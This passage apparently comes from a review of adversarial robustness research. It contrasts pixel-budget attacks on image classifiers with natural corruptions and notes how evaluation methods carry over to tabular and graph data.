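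The experiment covers one model, one dataset and four features, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that an attack taken from image research can give a badly misleading result on other data.

### Images as a test bed

The main argument for concentrating on images is that they make a good test bed. Rando and colleagues describe the early problems as well defined because the attacker wanted a wrong label, could change each pixel by at most 8/255, and could be judged by counting the wrong labels. This let researchers design strong attacks, prove certificates and discover when a defence had been tested badly. Rando and colleagues also describe resistance to such small changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. If researchers can't solve this simple problem, they have little reason to expect success on one they can't define precisely.

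Critics say the toy problem differs too much from real ones. Rando and colleagues, citing a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, say that resistance to small pixel changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Someone trying to get a banned photograph past a filter can crop it, mirror it, add a border or choose another photograph, and has no reason to keep every pixel within eight levels of the original. This person can defeat any filter that fails against small pixel changes, and may still easily evade one that withstands them.

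Drenkow and colleagues make a similar criticism based on natural changes to images. Limits on pixel changes often don't match real conditions, and common kinds of damage exceed them. Salt-and-pepper noise, for example, turns scattered pixels black or white. A pixel that goes from 100 to 255 has changed by about 19 times the usual limit, although the object in the picture may still be easy to recognise. Drenkow and colleagues argue that researchers should understand how models perform on natural images before concentrating on attacks, because natural corruption is more likely in practice.

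Work on other kinds of data supports part of each argument. The perturbation budget used for images transferred badly, because a small numerical change can alter the meaning of a table or the correct label of a node. Methods for finding faulty evaluations transferred much better. Mujkanovic and colleagues used adaptive attacks to expose weak graph defences. Feng and colleagues found that vanishing gradients made Bayesian networks appear robust, a problem that image researchers had already documented.
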